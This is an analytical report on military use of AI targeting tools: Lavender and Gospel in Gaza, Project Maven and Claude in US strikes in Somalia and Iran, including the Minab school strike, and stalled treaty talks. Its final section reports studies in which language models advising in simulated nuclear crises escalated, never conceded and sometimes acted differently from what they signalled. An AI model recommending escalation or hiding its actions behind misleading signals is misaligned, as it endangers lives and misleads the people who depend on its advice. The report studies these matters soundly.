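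The officers' accounts partly conflict, so it is unclear how many people died because of a Lavender score. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the military approved Lavender's lists for automatic use. Another said that everyone on the lists went into the tracking programs a few weeks into the war.

### What others have corroborated

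The IDF itself publicised the Gospel in November 2023 as a way "to produce targets at a fast pace". It also said that Israel had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. In the 2014 Gaza war, Israel attacked at most 6,231 targets in 51 days.

The best evidence on Lavender comes from Israeli officers speaking before the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their likely links to militants. The officer said Israel had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's claim that it uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist.

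Human Rights Watch also confirmed that Israel has a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but could not document when or where soldiers used any of these programs. The claims about 20-second checks and allowances for civilian deaths still rest on anonymous testimony. UPI (2024) reported that The Guardian had confirmed the Lavender story, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian, so the confirmation was not fully independent.

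*NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. It draws on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The film adds witnesses but not an independent investigator, because Abraham co-directed it.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

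If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, or under three working days for ten officers. If the officers checked only that each target was a man, they would have missed every man the software had marked by mistake.

The 10 per cent error rate came from a sample. If the sample contained 400 names, sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The score required to list someone as a target matters more than this sampling error. One officer said the military lowered that threshold when targets ran short, which brought in police and civil defence workers. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so the error rate would normally rise as the list grew.

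The military's own estimate of Hamas's size also casts doubt on the 10 per cent error rate. In 2023 it thought Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, about 7,000 names on the list would have belonged to other people. Some would have been members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered. But the error rate could be as low as 10 per cent only if Lavender found almost everyone in Hamas and several thousand people in Islamic Jihad, or if the military defined a militant loosely.

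The calculation is incomplete. The sample was checked for links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, while the legal test is whether someone belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in fighting. A correctly marked militant might have given his phone to a relative, who would then be bombed in his place. An error rate for targets also doesn't count the families who died with them. However, the military did not attack everyone on the list. Nobody has published an error rate for the older method of building a case by hand, so it's impossible to say whether Lavender was less accurate than the analysts it helped to replace.

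### How governments, courts and companies reacted

In April 2024 the White House spokesman John Kirby said the United States was looking into Israel's use of Lavender. Abraham's sources said the military had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. The other reasons they gave were that Israel wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon and that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed.

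That month a group of independent UN human rights experts, who do not speak for governments, issued a statement deploring the use of "purported AI" to commit "domicide", the mass destruction of homes (*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026)). By writing "purported", they left open whether the reports were true.

The main legal case, in which South Africa accuses Israel of genocide, began before Lavender became public. Suchman, a scholar of military technology, writes in an essay on the Gospel that the International Court of Justice opened hearings in January 2024. Israel says it acted in self-defence. A finding of genocide depends on what a state did and intended, so the judges could decide the case without ruling on whether software may propose targets.

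A few companies faced pressure over the services they sold to Israel. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some cloud and AI services, after journalists reported that Unit 8200 had used the company's servers to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft objected to mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms forbid, but kept other business with Israel. Earlier that year Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes this as one of several such changes among American technology companies.

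Other military uses of targeting software continued. Israel also used Lavender to look for targets in Lebanon. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) treats Lavender and the American Maven system as part of the same trend. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the US Army has received two Titan trucks, which carry AI targeting equipment from Palantir. The United States started work on Maven years before the war, so it was not simply copying Israel. But any government considering similar software could see that Israel had faced few penalties specifically for using it.

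### The software or the rules for using it

Israel's tolerance for civilian deaths had been changing for two decades. In 2002 it dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, killing him and 16 other people, 11 of them children. In 2003, influenced by the outcry and afraid of killing civilians, the air force used a smaller bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders, who escaped. In 2008 Israel began bombing the family homes of senior Hamas members but said it warned the families first. By 2014 it was bombing family homes systematically, and 606 people died in such attacks. The criticism of the Shehade bombing had led to restraint, but that restraint wore away before the military had Lavender.

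An argument between Israel's leaders in 2023 also points to the rules. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that two days into the war, the military chief told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the military did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets."

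The software mattered because the slow work of identifying targets had limited bombing in earlier wars, though nobody intended it as a safeguard. In those wars the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of useful ones after a few weeks. A rule allowing up to 20 civilian deaths per target permits up to 1,000 deaths for a list of 50 targets and up to 20,000 for a list of 1,000. Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders supplied the intent and AI the means. This overstates the software's role in the first two weeks, when the bombing was already intense and, although the Gospel was available, officers could not yet adopt Lavender's lists automatically.

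Most critics have objected to how Israel used the software. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham blamed the combination of AI and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) calls the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin suggests slowing down decisions and limiting such tools where civilians are present, but does not propose a ban. Human Rights Watch comes closer to rejecting the technology itself, arguing that positive-unlabeled learning is inadequate for identifying lawful targets.

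This emphasis is reasonable, since the reported allowances for civilian deaths would be just as disturbing if analysts had written the lists by hand. But it makes a norm against AI targeting less likely, much as calling NotPetya reckless did not rule out more careful cyberattacks. If the criticism is only that Israel's rules were too loose, another government can adopt the same software and promise stricter rules.

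The IDF's response suggests that an expectation has taken hold that a person must approve each target. In late 2023 the military said that AI helped it select many of its targets in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). After the Lavender report it played the technology down, comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet, and insisted that people make every decision. It did not defend letting a machine choose whom to kill. Israel's denials, like Iraq's over gas, imply that its officials recognise a rule, though an officer can satisfy this one in 20 seconds.

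## AI-generated targets in US operations, from Somalia to Iran

The US military began using AI to find targets well before the war in Gaza. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme to search drone footage for militants. By 2026 it had grown into the Maven Smart System, which helped American commanders choose targets in Iran, and senior officials publicly praised it. On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles also hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

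### Project Maven's first years

Engineers trained Maven's early computer vision software on large numbers of images until it could pick out vehicles and people in new footage. Google was the military's first technology partner on the project but pulled out in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting. The data company Palantir took its place.

For years the public knew little about where the US military had used Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the London-based monitoring group Airwars, takes much of the early history from a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. By then, US forces had spent more than a decade on a covert campaign of raids and drone strikes in Somalia, mainly against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Maven's first models were trained on thousands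 of hours of drone footage filmed there.

Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high." Early colonial bombing had drawn similarly little scrutiny. Manson reports that the early software detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia.

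In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

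If this account is right, the software worked as intended, since there was a vehicle, but it could not determine whether the people inside were fighters. Barakat spoke to reporters within weeks, so critics knew about the victims, but Maven's part in the attack stayed secret for seven years, until Manson's book came out in 2026.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Its study, published in November 2026, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, which are enough to calculate deaths per strike.

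| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher average death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

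Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets faster. But American policy changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have raised the death toll without any AI.

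A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to the study itself, drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". The Intercept, an American news site, published the research under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which gets the order of events right but suggests a causal link that the figures cannot establish.

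The study's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, is sound. It matters because supporters of AI targeting often promise greater precision. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That may be true of newer versions, but the military has not released the records that could support the claim.

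### Thousands of targets in Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other information into a single picture of the battlefield. When an officer picks a target on the screen, the system works out which unit is best placed to attack it and suggests a direction of attack and a weapon. After the strike, it can review damage reports and list new targets within minutes. A person still approves each strike, so Maven is a decision-support system, like the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza.

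Anthropic's AI model, Claude, became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Claude was still part of Maven when the war on Iran began. Anthropic later lost its military work in a dispute with the Pentagon.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article on a Bloomberg investigation. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel struck about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks of its war in Gaza. The White House said all the targets in Iran were legitimate, but reporters found destroyed civilian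 buildings.

Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That is close to the number American forces struck that day, but nobody has shown that they were the same targets. "Suggested" is also vague. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that the military has thousands of people who study satellite photos and build target lists ahead of possible wars. If Claude was mainly ranking targets from those lists, people had made the first judgment about what each building was, perhaps years earlier.

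Officials said little about Claude but were open about using AI. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The next day the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference that Maven let commanders identify and attack a target using one system, which he called "revolutionary".

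No government had talked about Stuxnet this way, and Israel played down its software after the reports on Lavender. Cooper and Stanley officially justified AI tools on ordinary military grounds, speed and advantage over the enemy. Other governments can quote them, which makes the war on Iran a more useful precedent. But the two officials spoke about the tools in general and did not say which strikes had depended on them.

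The speed also worried critics. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the British institute Chatham House, warned that approving targets could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion without checking it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though that isn't how long each target received, because many officers work at once and prepare some targets in advance. Still, Bloomberg's investigation found that Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

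### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. A wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis in an Amnesty International report cited by Air Force Times. By 2018, a satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

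On the morning of 28 February, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. AP (2026) reconstructed what followed from satellite images, video and interviews. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, but they said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes later, the man who had offered the lift heard the explosions. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, but AP could not verify how many weapons hit the school itself.

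Estimates of the death toll vary. Airwars puts it between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 of the dead by name, of whom 123 were children, all 13 or younger, and 34 were adults, including 26 school staff. AP reports that Iranian state media settled on 168. Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN story, attributes to state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, which is hard to reconcile with the 34 adults Airwars has named. Iran's ambassador to the UN gave a figure of at least 175, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and Turse (2026) used the same minimum in *Pentagon Report*. Airwars has the best-supported range because it checked individual names.

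The strike had several features of a shock event, a disaster that suddenly makes a practice hard to defend. Most of the victims were children, the building was plainly a school, and researchers could name nearly all the dead, whereas nobody could name any victims of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

Iran's government publicized the victims but controlled what people heard about them. The national football team wore "#168" pins at the World Cup, and Iran's negotiators with the United States called themselves "Minab 168". But the government had shut down the internet, and families feared punishment for speaking out. Amnesty accused the authorities of exploiting the families' suffering for propaganda. The government's handling of the deaths probably made it easier for some Americans to dismiss them as an enemy's talking point, even though American officials had privately accepted that the United States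 was responsible.

### Outdated data and a missed note

The immediate cause was old information. Central Command based the strike on coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to MontanaSports' *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. The agency still classified the building as a military target because it had once belonged to the base, Just Security explains.

An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the military's official database for developing targets, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database was built in the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's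 audit office had warned in 2020 about the system's problems.

The military had other chances to catch the mistake. Intelligence officers should check old targeting data against newer images or data, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper also notes that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Commanders can also order target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for first-day strikes would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence.

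Under orders from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut about 90 per cent of the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, a former official in one of the affected offices, told AP that the cuts stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that American forces should not attack.

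### AI's part in the mistake

In March, most officials did not blame AI. Investigators looked at whether AI models or other data tools had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that the cause was more likely "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists.

Bloomberg's investigation in September complicated this account by reporting that officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry included too much trust in AI among the causes, alongside the outdated data and the staff cuts. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Focus, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to spot outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, which it had not done for Minab. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike overstates this finding.

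The two accounts are compatible. The building was mislabeled before the Maven Smart System existed, so the software did not create the error. But people who believe a computer is checking their data have less reason to check it themselves. In Gaza, officers reportedly accepted Lavender's suggestions with hardly any review. At Central Command, some staff seem to have treated the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

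Slower work might not have saved the school, since staff had reviewed the building several times before the war and missed the change. But an analyst with an hour to check the building could have found the school's website.

The public does not know whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or whether it was already on a list that people had compiled before the war. Klare mentions a preliminary assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also says that AI's role is unclear. The public also does not know how long the approving officer looked at the target.

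Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers have missed. The addition suggests that such a check was possible and that Maven had not been doing it properly, though it was not an admission of fault.

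### The unpublished investigation

A US official told AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 11 March an initial inquiry pointed to an American strike and probably an intelligence error. Trump at first blamed Iran, later said he was not sure, and in late June said, "I don't think it was us."

Investigators from outside Central Command gave the command their findings in April. According to Egypt Independent, an official said the delay that followed was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Yet by July, military leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

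In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). Hegseth said on 20 October that the inquiry was continuing and that the Pentagon would publish the results when the time came, according to *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* (惠, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them by early December.

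### Congress and Maven's future

Members of Congress asked about AI almost at once. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar letter days earlier. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information.

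The questions were still open on 2 November, when *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Letters and requests do not oblige the Pentagon to change how it chooses targets. Congress could go further by calling officials to testify at hearings or by attaching conditions to Maven's budget, such as requiring a certain number of staff to review targets for civilian harm. A funding condition would be much stronger evidence of a new norm than another letter, because the military would have to change its practice to get the money.

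Bot Mutiny reports that the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders in 2026 that Maven would become a program of record, meaning it would have a regular place in the defence budget. Maven would then be harder to end than an experiment, because units would have trained on it and planned around it.

Some targeting experts see Minab as a reason to use more AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and alert a person to mismatches. That would be a sensible way to prevent this kind of mistake, but it would also weaken any objection to AI targeting that rests mainly on errors, just as better aircraft weakened the balloon ban.

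### Accepted practice or a turning point

The war on Iran can be read as the moment when open, large-scale AI targeting became acceptable, provided a person approves each strike. The United States used it against thousands of targets, and officials boasted of its speed. Even after a disaster, the government gave Maven a more secure place in its budget. Most critics asked for better checks and more information, which implies that the military may keep using the software. UN talks on autonomous weapons would not restrict it either, since they do not cover decision-support systems.

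This reading fits Bode and Huelss's theory that routine use can set a standard before diplomats agree on one. But nearly all the evidence comes from the government that uses the system. Other countries have said little, which is weak evidence that they accept the practice. They may have kept quiet because they want similar software, did not want to quarrel with Washington, or objected to the war itself and cared less about how the United States chose its targets.

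On a more hopeful reading, the deaths of children in Minab have changed the debate. After the Barisha attack in 2019, nobody outside the military knew to ask about AI. After the Minab strike in 2026, members of Congress asked about Maven by name within two weeks, investigators looked into its role, and Palantir changed the product. Governments that use AI targeting may now face the same questions whenever a strike goes badly wrong. That would be a modest norm of disclosure, although the Pentagon's handling of the investigation suggests that it does not yet consider itself bound by one.

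The evidence so far points towards acceptance of the technology, with more scrutiny of how people use it. The strike on the school in Minab was a poor basis for a campaign against AI targeting because the blame was spread so widely, whereas opponents of gas could blame the gas itself. A person or a program put the school on a target list, an old database mislabelled it, the Pentagon had cut the staff who might have noticed, and an ordinary cruise missile killed people there.

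The unpublished findings could still change this. If they show that Maven or Claude picked out the school and an officer approved it after a glance, critics will have their clearest case yet of AI targeting gone wrong, with named victims and an official account of the failure. The Pentagon can more easily present the strike as a record-keeping error, and argue that better software is the solution, if the findings show that an officer took the coordinates from a years-old list.

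## Attempts to set limits on military AI

While armies were using AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, governments were still debating which uses to allow. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. Most nuclear powers have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, Anthropic tried to limit what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain.

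### The case for and against a treaty on autonomous weapons

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, a year after the UN expert Christof Heyns called for a moratorium on them. Since 2017 they have worked through a Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. A government can accept that and still let a weapon pick its own targets, as long as a commander answers for the result. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) reports little progress beyond these principles, partly because China, Russia and the United States want different things.

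Most governments in the talks say existing law is not enough because the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. A human attacker has to tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the harm an attack will do, but the designers of an autonomous weapon make some of these judgments before anyone knows where an army will use it. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects are too unpredictable, and restricting the rest. According to the legal news site Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in 2026.

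Russia maintains that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary standards. Russia's argument has some force, since an indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever the weapon. But the law does not specify how much an operator must know about a target, or how long a weapon may search on its own. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. This is hard to reconcile with its first argument, because a treaty that only repeated existing law would not threaten any country's defence.

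China's position is less clear. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, notes that China has intermittently supported some kind of ban on autonomous weapons while its military tries to automate nearly every part of warfare. Researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets.

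### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November had to decide what would follow. The group had adopted a report in September, after the United States and Russia had weakened it. On the first day of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the proposed mandate then changed. Løvold criticizes the outcome, but the direction of the changes is clear from the drafts themselves.

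| Stage | What the expert group would have to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law and add rules where appropriate |
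| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first on the presumption that it would be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and a dozen countries had supported an even earlier deadline of one year. These countries then made repeated concessions to bring in Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

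The final mandate gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. It does not require the instrument to prohibit anything. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

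The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the headlines suggested. The CCW adopts protocols by consensus, so Russia or the United States could have blocked a treaty at the end of formal negotiations too. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" is a bigger loss, because a text that only describes existing law would now fulfil the mandate. The delay also does harm, because by the end of 2028 armies will have had two more years to build autonomous weapons and train with them.

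### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty, and they finished it the next year. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

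There may be enough support to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. In its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries at the conference as supporters. Jurist says the 98 either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is about half of all countries, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm usually needs before it spreads quickly. But some of the 98 may only be open to talks, which is a much smaller commitment than joining a treaty.

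A treaty made this way would bind only the countries that joined, and the main developers of autonomous weapons might stay out. It could still make the weapons harder to defend in public, as the mine treaty did for landmines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Countries on Russia's borders would have the same reason to avoid a ban on autonomous weapons, especially after watching Ukraine depend on drones.

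### Voluntary declarations

In line with its preference for voluntary standards, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty countries endorsed it. Sweijs and Romansky report that critics faulted the declaration for not defining "responsible" AI. The same criticism applied to the call to action from the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit, held in The Hague that year, which began a series of intergovernmental meetings.

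Support for the REAIM texts has since fallen. Hiebert reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. China had endorsed the first text but not this one. At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. Governments may have found the third document harder to sign because it tried to turn the earlier principles into practical steps.

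The American refusal to sign a nonbinding text weakens the case that voluntary standards can replace a treaty. If the US government objected only to binding law, it could have signed. But it may have disliked particular passages, and a different administration had signed the earlier text. Hiebert thinks middle powers should develop a code of conduct anyway and preserve it until the major powers see its value. Such a code might supply language for a later treaty, but the armies with the most advanced military AI could ignore it until then.

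### The pledge on nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the one area where the major powers have agreed on a limit to AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

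Agreement came easily because the pledge didn't require anyone to give up anything they wanted. Leaders guard their authority over nuclear weapons, and a machine that started a nuclear war by mistake could destroy the country that built it. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to allow retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership, is thought to have left the last step to officers in a bunker. In Ukraine, by contrast, jamming gives both armies a practical reason to remove the human operator. The pledge also fits Schelling's argument about recognisable limits, because "no machine may decide" is simpler than any rule about how much a machine may help.

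The pledge covers only the final decision, not the systems that shape it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both were willing to promise that a person would make the final decision.

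Countries have no good way to check whether others are keeping a promise to limit military AI. Sweijs and Romansky describe two ways to verify such a limit, which are to examine the software or monitor how the military uses it. Either would require access to some of a government's most closely guarded secrets. They point out that secrecy need not rule out inspections, since Norway and Britain worked out ways to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. But engineers can change software the day after inspectors leave, more easily than they could rebuild a warhead.

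A president could also keep the promise and still depend heavily on AI. If a program assessed the warning of an attack, predicted the enemy's actions and listed the possible responses, the president would still make the decision, but within limits the program had set. How AI models behave as advisers therefore matters.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war,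 and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation imitated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and informed only that model.

Payne found that the nuclear taboo did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear weapons, though strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to make concessions or withdraw. Deadlines changed the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other two models but won three-quarters of those with a deadline, while Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline.

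The simulation may exaggerate how aggressive such models would be in real use. It was a contest with a winner, which gave the models a reason to play to win, and it included only 21 games. Their refusal to concede is still worrying, because leaders have sometimes needed to accept defeat, as the United States did in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. An adviser that never proposes conceding leaves out that option.

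Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, ran a much larger but simpler test on eight American and Chinese models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned a crisis or conflict that might escalate. In those, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and had five options: do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The other scenarios dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

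The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose these options more often when also told that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.

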